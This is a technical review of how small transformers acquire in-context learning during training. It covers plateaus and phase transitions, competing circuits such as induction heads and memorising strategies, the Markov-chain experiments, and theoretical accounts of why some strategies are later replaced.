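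In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this test on several model families, including GPT-3 and PaLM. Small models ignored the flipped labels and kept to the usual meanings, while large models could follow the examples instead. They also replaced the meaningful labels with unrelated words, so a model had to learn which inputs went with which word to do the task. This ability also emerged mainly in larger models. Instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions, strengthened the ability to learn new pairings, but it strengthened the use of existing meanings more.

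A circuit that uses only the labels and the query cannot explain the results for large models. When the labels are "foo" and "bar", their names do not indicate a known task, so the model must learn the mapping from the pairs. This is task learning, which the small transformer did not need even in phase 3.

Small models ignore flipped labels, which fits the semi-context circuit better but is weak evidence that they have one. A model would also ignore flipped labels if it recognised a sentiment task from the reviews or the format, or if it classified the query without using the examples. The comparison is also between models of different sizes, not checkpoints of one model, so small language models should not be treated as large ones stuck in phase 2.

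*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports further evidence that models respond to how items and labels are paired. The experiments compared ordinary and flipped labels in LLaMa and Falcon models, averaging results over 100 runs. Where a model did better than chance with the ordinary labels, flipping them usually made its performance significantly worse. The entropy of the predictions, a measure of how uncertain the model is, also differed significantly. This is useful evidence because entropy does not depend on which answer the researchers count as correct.

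Studies of the circuits inside language models suggest a different main mechanism. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho et al., 2025) describes a circuit that copies representations of the examples' labels, which the model's output layer then decodes into an answer. Disabling the steps of this circuit seriously damaged in-context learning. Copying a label makes sense in sentiment classification, where the right label usually appears in the prompt. In the artificial task the right label is usually absent, and under elimination a label's presence counts as evidence against it.

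Cho and colleagues also found other mechanisms that solve the same tasks in parallel, so a language model could still contain a mechanism that uses labels without their pairing. The semi-context circuit shows that a network can benefit from labels without matching them to items. This resembles the random-label finding but does not yet explain it, because the shuffled-label test was on the small transformer and cannot show that language models use labels in the same way. Researchers could test this by looking for attention heads in a language model that carry label information to the query regardless of the paired text, and then ablating them. If these heads explain the finding, the model should lose most of the benefit it gets from examples with random labels.

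## When do the phases merge, vanish or go unseen in the accuracy curve?

The three plateaus appear with the experiment's default settings: three tasks, 64 classes, four examples and one attention head per layer. Minegishi and colleagues changed these settings one at a time. Some changes remove the first plateau, others remove the second, and some leave a single jump to 100%. With more heads or more layers, accuracy can rise without any plateaus.

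A plateau may be missing from the accuracy curve because the model skipped that phase and never formed the circuit, which is the usual explanation. The circuit may instead have formed but lasted too briefly to show, or its accuracy may have been too close to that of the next circuit. Simultaneous improvement in other parts of the model may also have hidden the plateau. The accuracy curve alone doesn't show which of these happened.

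### Changing the training data

| Change from the default | Effect on the accuracy curve |
|---|---|
| One task | A single rise |
| Up to 18 tasks | Lower first plateau and a longer wait, but still sudden jumps |
| 32 classes | No first plateau |
| 128 or 256 classes | No second plateau |
| More variation within each class | No second plateau, and in the extreme case no first plateau either |
| Some classes much more frequent | The first or second plateau tends to disappear |
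| Some tasks much more frequent | Little change in the average, but large differences between tasks |
| Query's class in more of the prompts | A smoother rise |
| Query's class repeated within a prompt | The first plateau tends to disappear |
| 16 or more examples | A single jump |

The effect of the number of tasks is the easiest to explain. With one task, each class has only one label, so a model that uses the query alone can reach 100%. With T tasks, such a model must choose among about T labels, and the first plateau falls roughly in proportion to 1/T. The longer wait also makes sense, because 18 tasks give the model 1,152 pairings to store instead of 192. The four pairs in the prompt are still enough to identify the task almost every time.

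Minegishi and colleagues explain the other changes mainly by how much the model gains from using only part of the context and by how hard the item-label pairs are to memorise.

### How much the labels are worth

The semi-context circuit produces a visible plateau only if the labels noticeably improve accuracy. According to the elimination formula, the improvement is too small to notice with 128 or more classes, which would explain why the second plateau disappears. This explanation is an extrapolation, because Minegishi and colleagues tested the formula only with two tasks and up to 32 classes.

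The formula doesn't explain why the first plateau disappears with 32 classes. With three tasks and a different label for every class, elimination would raise accuracy only from 33% to 38%. Label frequencies could explain it better. If each task draws its labels independently, about 36% of the labels would belong to no class in a given task. Four different labels would then rule out a given wrong task in 83% of prompts, compared with 43% for 64 classes. The model would therefore gain a lot by using the labels early, and it would have only half as many pairings to memorise, which could shorten phase 1.

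The same reasoning suggests another explanation for why the phases seem to merge with longer prompts. Minegishi and colleagues saw several phases with up to about eight examples and a single jump with 16 or more. They suggest that a larger context makes it much easier to learn a circuit that uses the context, so the model no longer needs the intermediate phases. But more examples also provide more labels. By a rough calculation, a model using only the labels and the query could exceed 90% accuracy with 16 examples if the labels are drawn independently. The second plateau would then be hard to distinguish from the final level, even if the semi-context circuit still formed first.

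The attention maps for 16 examples show the full-context patterns, but they come from a model that had already reached 100% accuracy. Tracking the attention metrics throughout training would show whether the semi-context circuit appeared before these patterns.

Longer prompts don't make every task easier to learn. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (*The emergence of sparse attention*, 2025) trained small transformers on prompts in which one pair matches the query and the model must copy its value. The training time before the models could do this grew with the number of pairs to the power of 2.25, so doubling the pairs made it almost five times as long. Attention usually starts out spread nearly evenly across the prompt, so the one useful pair gets less weight when the prompt is longer. In the meta-learning task, every pair is evidence about the task, so adding pairs doesn't dilute the useful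 information in this way.

### How hard the pairs are to memorise

Variation within a class makes its label harder to memorise, because the model gets a different version of the item each time. Two versions of a class are almost identical at the default noise level, ε = 0.1, but have a similarity of only about 0.5 at ε = 1. Minegishi and colleagues found that the second plateau disappears as ε increases, and that at ε = 1 the first is gone too. They argue that when labels are hard to memorise, the model uses the context instead and doesn't form the non-context circuit. They say the semi-context circuit disappears too because it also depends on memorised labels.

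This argument comes from earlier work on copying tasks, where a model that can't memorise an answer can take it from the prompt. In the meta-learning task the model can rarely do this, because even the full-context circuit relies on stored pairings. Difficulty in memorising should therefore slow all three circuits, and it isn't obvious why the model would skip just the first two. Slower memorising may give the attention layers time to develop. By the time the model knows the candidate labels of each class, it may already be able to use the examples, so its accuracy never levels off. Minegishi and colleagues did not measure memorisation separately, so this explanation remains untested.

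They give the same explanation for skewed class frequencies. In these experiments, the k-th most common class has a frequency proportional to k^−α. At α = 1, the most common of 64 classes would make up 21% of the items and the rarest 0.3%, so the model would have few chances to learn the rare ones. But the skew also makes copying more useful. If the items are independent draws, the query's class would appear among the four examples in about 23% of prompts, compared with 6% when all classes are equally common. Because the experiment changes both at once, it can't show which one removes the plateaus.

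To make copying more useful, Minegishi and colleagues increased p_B, the share of prompts whose examples include the query's class, and found that accuracy rose more smoothly. In a second experiment, they kept p_B at 0.25 and found that including more examples from the query's class tended to remove the first plateau. Copying also creates a new accuracy level between the first two plateaus. At p_B = 0.25, a model that copies when it can and otherwise uses the phase 1 strategy would be right about 52% of the time.

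The evidence that repetition speeds up copying itself is better. In Zucchet and colleagues' copying task, repeating the query within training prompts made the ability emerge up to four times sooner, even on test prompts without repetition. Too much repetition led to strategies that worked only on repetitive prompts, such as choosing the most frequent value.

A circuit can exist without producing a plateau, most clearly when task frequencies are skewed. If the frequencies of three tasks are proportional to 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the tasks make up about 55%, 27% and 18% of the training sequences. A model that uses only the query then does best by always giving the label from the most common task. It is right nearly every time on that task and almost never on the other two. Minegishi and colleagues observed this pattern and describe the rarer tasks as skipping the non-context circuit. The network still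 has that circuit, but it gives the wrong answers for the rarer tasks.

### More heads and more layers

With two attention heads per layer, accuracy rises smoothly. One head keeps the non-context pattern in both layers, and the other ends with the full-context pattern. With four heads, two take each role. Accuracy also rises smoothly with 8 and 16 heads.

In the two-head model, the second head passes through an intermediate pattern before reaching its final one. Around step 30,000, its label attention is high in the first layer and its bigram metric rises sharply in the second. This combination is the semi-context pattern, but accuracy doesn't jump when it appears. Minegishi and colleagues call this a hidden circuit emergence. They suggest that having several heads makes the overall improvement smoother by letting the model explore circuits in parallel.

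The idea is plausible, but which head does what is less clear than the description implies. The second head in layer 2 can use what both layer 1 heads added to the residual stream, and calling two heads "head 2" does not make them a separate circuit. Attention maps also don't show whether the non-context head still contributes to the answer late in training, but ablating it at different checkpoints would.

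Adding layers has a similar effect on the accuracy curve. Attention-only models with two or three layers show several phases, while models with four or five do not. In all of them, the full-context patterns end up in the first two layers. Minegishi and colleagues give attention maps for the deeper models only after training, so it isn't known whether those models also pass through a hidden semi-context phase.

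More heads and layers don't always make learning smooth. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained transformers to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. The loss still dropped abruptly in one-layer models with several heads and in models with two, four or six layers. Zucchet and colleagues also found a sharp transition in a two-layer transformer with four heads.

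Several heads can also produce more steps. In the simplified linear attention model of *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), one head at a time becomes active and learns the strongest remaining feature, so the loss falls in several abrupt drops. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that a simplified version of Muon, a newer optimizer, removes this one-head-at-a-time learning. The smooth curve of the two-head model must therefore depend on the task and the training procedure as well as the number of heads.

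### How an average can hide a jump

Suppose a model has to learn ten skills, each needed for a tenth of the test questions. Accuracy on each skill rises from 0 to 100% in 1,000 steps, and the model starts learning each skill when it finishes the previous one.

| Step | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
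| 1,500 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 15% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 20% |

Average accuracy rises in a straight line for 10,000 steps. Each skill gains 10 points in 100 steps, far above the 2.5-point threshold for a phase boundary, but the average gains only 1 point over the same steps.

If the skills started 5,000 training steps apart, the average would rise 10 points at a time and stay flat for 4,000 steps between rises. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) gives the general condition: training looks stage-like when the gaps between skills are long enough for the model to finish learning one before the next begins to emerge.

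Skills also differ in how often the model needs them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a simple model in which the loss is the sum of the frequencies of all skills not yet learned:

loss(s) ≈ Σ p_i, summed over the skills i not learned at s,

where *s* marks how far training has progressed and p_i is how often skill *i* is needed. Learning a skill needed for 0.1% of predictions lowers the loss by only 0.001, however suddenly it happens. A language model may learn a great many such skills, so the overall loss can look smooth.

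Averaging over skills doesn't necessarily explain why the two-head transformer's accuracy shows no jump, because every query there needs the same kind of inference. Averaging could hide a jump only if accuracy jumped at different times for different classes or tasks, which could be checked by plotting a separate accuracy curve for each. The heads might instead improve the answer to each query gradually, in which case there would be no hidden jump.

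### Looking for jumps inside a smooth loss

A masked language model, which predicts missing words from the text around them, gives a real example of how the spacing between breakthroughs affects the loss curve. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), the normally trained model's predictions from short and long contexts all improved at once. When the researchers suppressed an attention pattern linked to syntax, the breakthroughs came one after another, starting with the longest contexts. The loss then fell much more gradually, although phrase-level performance still showed clear transitions.

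These researchers knew which abilities to look for. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) developed POLCA, a method that searches for breakthroughs without a list of skills. It tracks the loss on each example separately instead of averaging over all of them. Because one example may depend on several skills, it also divides each change in that loss among different directions in the space of the model's weights.

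The researchers choose directions along which the loss curves most strongly at various checkpoints. For a direction *b* and an example *x*, the change in loss between checkpoints *t* and *t* + 1 is roughly

⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ × ⟨b, θ_{t+1} − θ_t⟩,

where θ_t stands for the weights. The first factor is the slope of the loss along *b*, and the second is how far the weights moved in that direction. POLCA adds a correction for curvature and sums the changes over training. It then groups examples whose curves have a similar shape, on the assumption that they rely on the same skill.

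The first test used a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not reveal the skill of carrying, since only 51% of the examples in the best group involved a carry. With POLCA, 97% of the examples in the best group involved a carry, and the group contained about 74% of the carries counted.

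Kangaslahti and colleagues also counted the groups whose breakthrough came after the overall loss had levelled off at step 1,000. These made up 35.5% of the groups with POLCA and none of those based on the ordinary loss. The breakthroughs were not necessarily abrupt, because the formula places a breakthrough where a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. With random directions, the share fell to 3.1%, although the best group still consisted of 90% carries.

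The researchers then trained a three-layer language model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. POLCA found groups that matched grammatical constructions, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some groups showed sudden changes along one direction in weight space while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth. This is good evidence that more structured learning can occur even when the loss curve is smooth, at least in small models. But POLCA identifies directions rather than circuits, and it doesn't show which attention heads changed or what they compute.

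A smooth accuracy curve can hide sudden jumps, but it isn't evidence of them, because some improvements may be gradual. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) tracked separate skills in transformers trained on algebra problems. The ability to copy facts from the prompt appeared in a sharp transition. Later skills, such as finding an answer by elimination, developed more gradually and at about the same time.

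### Does a jump in attention mean a jump in function?

The semi-context pattern around step 30,000 shows that attention changed in the two-head model, but it doesn't show that the model began to solve the task differently at that moment. The softmax can make a steady change in the weights look sudden. Zucchet and colleagues give the attention to one position among T, when all the others have equal scores, as

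α = 1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−Δa)),

where Δa is how far that position's score lies above the rest. Take the nine positions of the default task and let Δa rise steadily from −4 to 4. In the first half of the rise, attention grows only from 0.002 to 0.11. In the second half it reaches 0.87.

A head could also start attending to the labels before the classifier has learned to use them, so attention would change before accuracy.

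Gopalani and Hu observed attention and performance changing at different times. The share of a model's attention that went to the positions needed for the answer rose gradually, and much of the rise came while the loss was barely falling. The loss then dropped suddenly. This suggests that the timing of one change is not a reliable guide to the timing of the other.

Interventions during training show that attention affects learning. Multiplying the attention to the correct positions by 10 made the model learn sooner, and reducing it delayed learning. Giving a new model the query and key weights of a trained one removed the plateau. Giving it the trained model's MLP weights did not help in the same way.

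To find out whether a component's function changes abruptly, researchers have to measure its contribution at each checkpoint. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) ablates one connection between components at a time and measures how much the prediction changes. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies a similar test to checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model. At the first checkpoint of the smaller version, removing 16 heads that respond to repeated tokens reduced the margin in favour of a repeated label from 0.11 to −1.96, so those heads already affected the answer.

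The same kind of test would work on the two-head transformer. Researchers could block the query's attention to the labels in the first layer at closely spaced checkpoints around step 30,000. If the resulting drop in accuracy grew suddenly as the semi-context pattern appeared, the formation of the hidden circuit would be a real change in how the model answers. If the drop grew slowly, or accuracy didn't drop, the jump would be only in the attention metric.

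## Why does one circuit form before another, and why are some later replaced?

Minegishi and colleagues show the order in which their circuits appear, but their experiments don't explain it. In their task, each new circuit was more accurate than the last. But transformers trained on other tasks can learn to handle tasks that were not in their training data, then lose that ability with further training.

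Cole Gibson, Wenping Cui and Gautam Reddy study both questions in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They use a task simple enough that they can calculate how fast a circuit should grow.

### Sequences from a fixed set of chains

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A table of these probabilities, the transition matrix, defines the chain. Before training, Gibson and colleagues randomly draw K transition matrices over the same ten states and keep them fixed. Every training sequence comes from one of these K chains. The transformer receives up to 256 states and must predict each one from those before it, with no label for the chain that produced them. It has two layers, each with one attention head and an MLP.

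A network can solve this task through task recognition, in which it stores the K matrices and identifies which one produced the sequence. This fails on a chain that was not in the training set. The network can also use task learning, in which it estimates the transition probabilities from the sequence itself, and this works on any chain.

Both approaches can use the frequencies of either single states or neighbouring pairs. This gives four reference predictors, and the researchers compare the network with them at each checkpoint.

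| Predictor | What it measures in the sequence | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | How often each state occurs | The most common states, whatever the current one is |
| 2-Gen | How often each state follows each other state | The states that have followed the current one |
| 1-Mem | How often each state occurs | The transitions of the stored chains that fit these frequencies |
| 2-Mem | How often each state follows each other state | The transitions of the stored chains that fit these pairs |

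Take a version with three states and the sequence A B A C A B B A. The generalising predictors use the formulas

1-Gen: P(next = x) = (count of x + 1) / (length + number of states),

2-Gen: P(next = x) = (times x followed the current state + 1) / (times any state followed it + number of states).

1-Gen gives A the highest probability, 5/11 or 45%, because A is the most common state. But A has never followed A in this sequence. 2-Gen gives A a probability of only 1/6 and gives 3/6 to B, which has followed A twice.

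The memorising predictors instead calculate how likely each stored chain is. For 2-Mem,

P(chain k | sequence) ∝ p_k(s₁) × T_k(s₁ → s₂) × … × T_k(s_{n−1} → s_n),

where p_k(s) is the overall frequency of state *s* in chain *k*, and T_k gives its transition probabilities. 2-Mem then averages the chains' transition probabilities from the current state, using these values as weights. 1-Mem does the same but identifies the chain from p_k alone.

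Identifying a known chain takes less evidence than estimating an unknown one. With 128 chains, 2-Mem comes close to its best performance after about 100 states, while 2-Gen needs about 10,000 to perform comparably. On training sequences of 256 states, a network that memorises successfully will therefore have a lower loss than one that generalises.

### Three routes through training

The network's predictions nearly always resemble those of one of the four predictors, and the loss plateaus near the values these predictors would achieve. The order in which the network comes to resemble them depends on the number of chains.

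| Number of chains (K) | Order of strategies |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | 1-Gen, then 1-Mem, then 2-Mem |
| From about 94 to about 7,000 | 1-Gen, then 2-Gen, then 2-Mem |
| Above about 7,000 (an extrapolation) | 1-Gen, then 2-Gen |

1-Gen comes first on every route because it needs almost no change in attention. An untrained head spreads its attention nearly evenly, so its output is already an average over the states in the sequence. The first MLP only has to turn that average into a prediction.

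With few chains, the network then learns to recognise them, changing gradually from 1-Mem to 2-Mem. With more chains, it changes abruptly from 1-Gen to 2-Gen in one step and can then predict sequences from chains it has never seen.

In the middle range, this ability is temporary. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) introduced the task and identified the same four algorithms. In its experiments with 128 chains, the error on both familiar and new chains fell after about 600 training steps. The error on new chains then rose again, while the error on familiar chains did not. Researchers call this transient in-context learning. The network was still improving on the training loss, which covers only the training chains.

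Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits behind these strategies by ablating connections between components. For 2-Gen, the network uses an induction circuit. Its second layer estimates the transition probabilities by averaging over the states that followed every earlier occurrence of the current one, rather than copying from a single match. Gibson and colleagues call it a statistical induction head, following Edelman and colleagues (2024).

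In 2-Mem, the first layer still attends to the previous state, but the second spreads its attention over the whole sequence. The resulting average is a task vector that identifies the chain, and the second MLP uses it to make the prediction. So when the network goes from generalising to memorising, it keeps its first-layer attention pattern and changes what the second layer does. The evidence for this circuit is strongest when the number of chains, K, is low. With 64 or 128 chains, models restricted to the traced connections performed poorly unless the researchers restored many others.

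### Why the induction circuit appears suddenly

To explain the jump from 1-Gen to 2-Gen, Gibson and colleagues built a much smaller model. All ten states are statistically alike, so a single number can often replace a matrix of weights. The model has no MLPs and predicts with a weighted mix of four things: the last state, the first layer's average, the second layer's average, and the result of applying both layers in turn.

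When they trained it, the weight on simply repeating the last state quickly fell to zero, which left the 1-Gen solution. After that, two attention parameters did nearly all the work. The first, δ, raises the first layer's attention to the previous state. The other, β, raises the second layer's attention to positions where the first layer has recorded the current state. If A₁ and A₂ are the attention weights in the two layers and N is the last position, then

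A₁(i, j) ∝ e^δ if j = i − 1, and 1 otherwise,

A₂(N, j) ∝ e^(β r_j),

where r_j is the share of position *j*'s first-layer attention that falls on copies of the current state. When δ is large, r_j is close to 1 if the current state came just before position *j*, and close to 0 otherwise. When β is large too, the second layer attends only to the positions where r_j is close to 1. Averaging the states there gives the 2-Gen prediction.

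Each parameter seems useless without the other. If β is zero, the second layer doesn't use what the first has recorded. If δ is zero, the first layer records only an average of everything so far. A rough calculation gives a reduction in loss proportional to β × δ. If so, a network that starts with both at zero would gain nothing from a small change in either one alone. Two negative values would also reduce the loss as much as two positive ones, although only positive values lead to an induction circuit.

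A more careful calculation finds two weak statistical effects that push both parameters upwards from the start.

The effect on δ arises because the next state is slightly more likely than chance to match the state before the current one. In the formula, the average excess over chance comes from states that tend to repeat. A little extra attention to the previous state therefore improves the prediction slightly, even without an induction circuit. This benefit comes through the first layer's average, which is not part of the final solution.

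To see the effect on β, suppose B often follows A. An A has often just occurred before a B, so at each B the first layer's average over all the states so far contains slightly more A than usual. If the current state is A, matching it against these averages gives the Bs a little more attention, and B is a likely next state. One extra A matters less in a longer average, so the effect at position *i* is proportional to 1/i. Summed over the sequence, the effect is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is roughly log N.

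Near the start, the two parameters grow according to

dβ/dt ≈ I log N / (3N),

dδ/dt ≈ (F + β I log N) / (3N).

Here *t* is training time, and the factor of 3 appears because three terms of the mix have equal weight at this stage. *F* measures the tendency to return to the state before the current one and is about 0.08 for ten states. *I* measures how strongly the next state depends on the current one and is positive whenever the two are dependent.

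So β rises at a steady rate, while δ starts slowly and speeds up as β grows. The loss barely changes while both are small. Once they reach about 1, the exponentials in the softmax quickly concentrate the attention, each layer's pattern makes the other's more useful, and the loss drops steeply. The circuit therefore develops throughout the plateau, much as Gopalani and Hu found in their addition task.

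The equations also predict how long the plateau lasts. β grows at a rate proportional to log N / N and has to reach about 1, so the induction circuit should take a time of order N / log N to form. Increasing the sequence length from 256 to 1,024 should make it take about 3.2 times as long.

### How well the theory holds up

Gibson and colleagues tested the mechanism by removing one of the two effects. They replaced the second-to-last state of each sequence with a fresh random draw, so it no longer helped predict the next state. This sets F to zero but leaves the longer-range statistics unchanged. β should then still grow in proportion to *t*, while δ should grow in proportion to *t*², because only β now drives it. Both predictions held in the small model. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since there is no reason to expect that exact change in growth under a different explanation of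 the plateau.

The predicted formation time held in the small model and in a two-layer transformer without the first MLP. Both were trained with stochastic gradient descent and used a simple position encoding, which adds a learned number to each attention score based on the distance between the two positions. When the loss covers every position, not just the last, the prediction becomes N / (log N)², and a similar network matched this too.

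The formula fails in other training setups. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, rescales each weight's update by the typical size of its gradient, which can cancel the effect of sequence length. When models were trained with AdamW on every position, the formation time was roughly constant across sequence lengths. The formula also failed with rotary position encoding, which represents position by rotating the queries and keys. Smaller initial weights also disrupted the simple growth laws.

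The transformer that produced the three routes used both AdamW and rotary encoding, as many language models do. It still formed its induction circuit abruptly, so the pattern of a plateau followed by a steep drop seems to hold more generally than the formula for the plateau's length. But we can't use the theory to calculate when an induction circuit will appear in a typical language model.

It may still help explain why the full-context circuit forms last in the in-context meta-learning task. That circuit also needs both layers to change, whereas the semi-context circuit needs only one new attention pattern, in the first layer. But the weak effects that start the process depend on the statistics of the training data, so they would be different for that task and someone would have to calculate them.

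Gibson and colleagues expect deeper networks to go through a series of transitions when the data contain longer-range patterns. They cite Edelman and colleagues' finding that transformers also learn correlations among three states.

### The threshold near 94 chains

After the first plateau, the network could go on to memorise or to generalise. Gibson and colleagues explain which happens as a race between two circuits that develop at the same time. Suppose the network's prediction is a mix,

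prediction = θ × (induction circuit's prediction) + (1 − θ) × (memorising circuit's prediction).

Training increases θ when the induction circuit gives the correct next state a higher probability than the memorising circuit does. The gradient that reaches each circuit is scaled by its weight in the mix, so the circuit that is ahead learns faster. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would eventually have made better predictions.

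Memorising the chains takes longer when there are more of them, but the induction circuit takes about the same time to form however many there are, because it doesn't store any of them. The threshold is where the two times are about equal, which was near K = 94 in these experiments. Park and colleagues found a similar change at about 64 chains, with sequences twice as long, so the exact number depends on the set-up.

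The results near the threshold support this explanation. The researchers trained 64 models on the same 94 chains, changing only the random seed. Some models formed the induction circuit early, others had not formed it after 50,000 steps, and few formed it in between.

Alternatively, the network might generalise above the threshold simply because 2-Gen is then the better strategy. 1-Mem becomes less accurate with more chains, because many of them have similar state frequencies. To test whether speed itself matters, the researchers intervened on the learning of each strategy.

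One experiment made the induction circuit form more slowly by reducing the gradient through the first layer's attention to the previous state to a tenth of normal. This didn't change what the network computes from a given set of weights. The number of chains above which networks generalise instead of memorising roughly doubled. Since neither strategy had become more or less accurate, this is strong evidence that how quickly a circuit forms affects which strategy the network learns.

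The researchers also made memorising easier by giving the second MLP the true identity of the chain, which raised the threshold about tenfold. This result also fits the race explanation, but it is weaker evidence because a network that knows the chain can predict more accurately as well as learn faster, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. In both experiments, the researchers checked that the change had little effect on how fast the other circuit developed.

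### When there are too many chains to store

Above the first threshold, the network generalises and later memorises. Gibson and colleagues measured how long this takes, from the appearance of the induction circuit until the training loss fell below the loss of 2-Gen, which is possible only with some memorisation. The wait grew rapidly with K and fitted the formula

waiting time ∝ (K₂ − K)^(−2), with K₂ ≈ 7,000.

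According to this formula, the wait becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains, so a network trained on more would never stop generalising. A second estimate uses the number of chains on which the network beats 2-Gen. Above about 256 chains, the network memorised only some of them. The share it memorised fell steadily as K increased, and a straight line through the results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains.

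The two estimates agree reasonably well, but both extrapolate beyond the data. A network that never memorises also looks the same as one that would memorise after a much longer run. The second threshold is therefore less certain to exist than the first.

The proposed cause is a limit on how much the memorising circuit can store and retrieve. To study this, the researchers built a simplified version of the circuit without an induction head. One MLP encodes each neighbouring pair of states, the model averages these encodings into one vector, and a second MLP makes a prediction from that vector and the current state. They then looked for the number of chains at which this model could no longer beat 2-Gen.

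Adding a layer to the encoding MLP made almost no difference. Removing a hidden layer from the second MLP lowered the limit by about a factor of ten, and a longer vector raised it steeply. Retrieving the right transition probabilities from thousands of stored sets therefore seems much harder than working out which chain produced a sequence.

The simplified model supports this general idea better than it supports the figure of 7,000. The version with a limit in the thousands had two hidden layers in its second MLP, while the full transformer's second MLP has one. With one hidden layer, the simplified model's limit was only around 100.

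### Loss against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) also describes the shift from generalising to memorising, but without referring to circuits. It treats training as weighing hypotheses, and models the network's output as a weighted average of two predictors whose weights change during training. The memorising predictor assumes that every sequence comes from one of the training tasks, while the generalising predictor assumes that it could come from any task of the same general kind.

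Each predictor's weight depends on how well it fits the data and how complex it is. Early in training there is little evidence, so a simple predictor has the advantage even if it fits slightly worse. As evidence builds up, a better fit increasingly outweighs the extra complexity. The memorising predictor fits the training tasks better, but it is more complex because it has to store all of them. This explains why a network might generalise first and memorise later, and why more tasks delay the change.

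Wurgaft and colleagues tested the account on three problems: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression, and a classification task related to Reddy's. With three adjustable parameters, the formula predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions not used to fit it. The account also predicts that the time a network takes to switch to memorising more than doubles when the number of tasks doubles.

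This is impressive as a description of behaviour. Park and colleagues had also found that a mix of their four algorithms reproduced a network's predictions almost exactly. But a good fit to the outputs doesn't show that the network contains a separate circuit for each predictor, because the method doesn't involve examining the network's internals.

The loss-complexity account and the race sometimes lead to different predictions. If the weights depend only on fit, complexity and the amount of training, two networks trained on the same chains for the same time should behave alike. But at K = 94, networks that differed only in their random seed ended up with different strategies. Slowing down the induction circuit also moved the threshold, although it changed neither the fit nor the complexity of either predictor. The loss-complexity account could count a circuit that learns slowly as more complex,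 but complexity would then no longer be a property of the strategy alone.

The two accounts could differ about the end of training when the number of chains is very large. If the memorising predictor always fits better, it should eventually become dominant with enough training, however many chains there are. If storage is limited, it will never become dominant above some number of chains. The measured waiting times don't show which account is right, because they grow faster than K under both. The accounts could also be combined, since a network that can't store all the chains can't fit as well as the ideal memorising predictor.

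### Circuits that compete and share parts

Two circuits that race to form slow each other down, but they can also help each other form if they share a component. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports both effects in a two-layer transformer that learned to label handwritten characters. The training set had 12,800 classes of character, each with a fixed label. Each prompt contained a query and two labelled images, one of which always belonged to the query's class, so the model could either copy that image's label or use the label it had memorised for the class.

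To test whether the model was copying labels from the prompt or relying on memory, the researchers swapped the labels of the two images in test prompts. A model that copies gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the original. Copying dominated at first. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and then copying faded.

The strategy that replaced it still worked well only if the correct label was in the prompt, but it didn't matter which image the label was next to. Singh and colleagues call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning, in which the model uses information stored in its weights to pick the right label from those in the prompt.

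This mechanism resembles the semi-context circuit, but it copies the right label, while the semi-context circuit uses the labels as evidence about which task applies. The semi-context circuit is only a middle stage in the task of Minegishi and colleagues. Here, the correct label is always in the prompt, so a similar strategy is enough to solve the task, and the model ends with it. Whether training replaces a circuit therefore depends on the task as well as the circuit.

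The copying circuit and its replacement use nearly the same second layer, which copies a label to the output. The change happens in the first layer, where heads that attended to the previous token begin to attend to their own position. When the researchers combined the final second layer with first layers from earlier checkpoints, the model behaved as it had at those checkpoints, except very early in training. In the Markov-chain task, the network instead kept its first-layer attention and changed its second layer.

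Sharing a layer seems to help copying emerge. When Singh and colleagues assigned new random labels in every prompt, only copying could work, yet the model got stuck on a long plateau. It learned to copy much sooner on the original data, where it could also use its memory. It also learned quickly on the random labels when they gave it the second layer of a fully trained model and froze that layer.

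That trained model had been through a copying phase, which could have affected its second layer. The researchers therefore repeated the test with second layers from a model whose training data had never allowed copying. These also helped, but only when taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that model's training. Layers taken earlier were presumably not developed enough, and those taken later may have been too specialised. Once the memory-based strategy had fully formed, switching to data that allowed copying no longer made copying appear.

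This mix of cooperation and competition is called "coopetition". Loss and complexity alone do not easily explain it. Copying took longer to form when the rival strategy was removed from the data, even though removing it should have favored copying over its rival.

Singh and colleagues summarise the interaction in a small mathematical model with the loss

(L_copy + μ) × L_memory + α‖a ⊗ d‖².

L_copy is small when the vectors **a**, **b** and **c** all have their correct values, and L_memory is small when **d**, **b** and **c** do. The shared vectors **b** and **c** represent the second layer, while **a** and **d** represent the two ways of using the first. The last term models the competition between these two uses by penalising having both **a** and **d** at once. If μ is above zero, perfect copying still leaves some loss, so the memory-based strategy is better in the end. But copying develops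 first because **a** has only 20 numbers to learn, while **d** has 160.

In simulations, copying appeared and then faded, as in the transformer. This is modest evidence for the model, because the researchers chose the parameters to represent what they had already seen. But the model also yields a new prediction that if μ were zero, copying would be as good as memory in the long run, and the network should keep it because it forms first.

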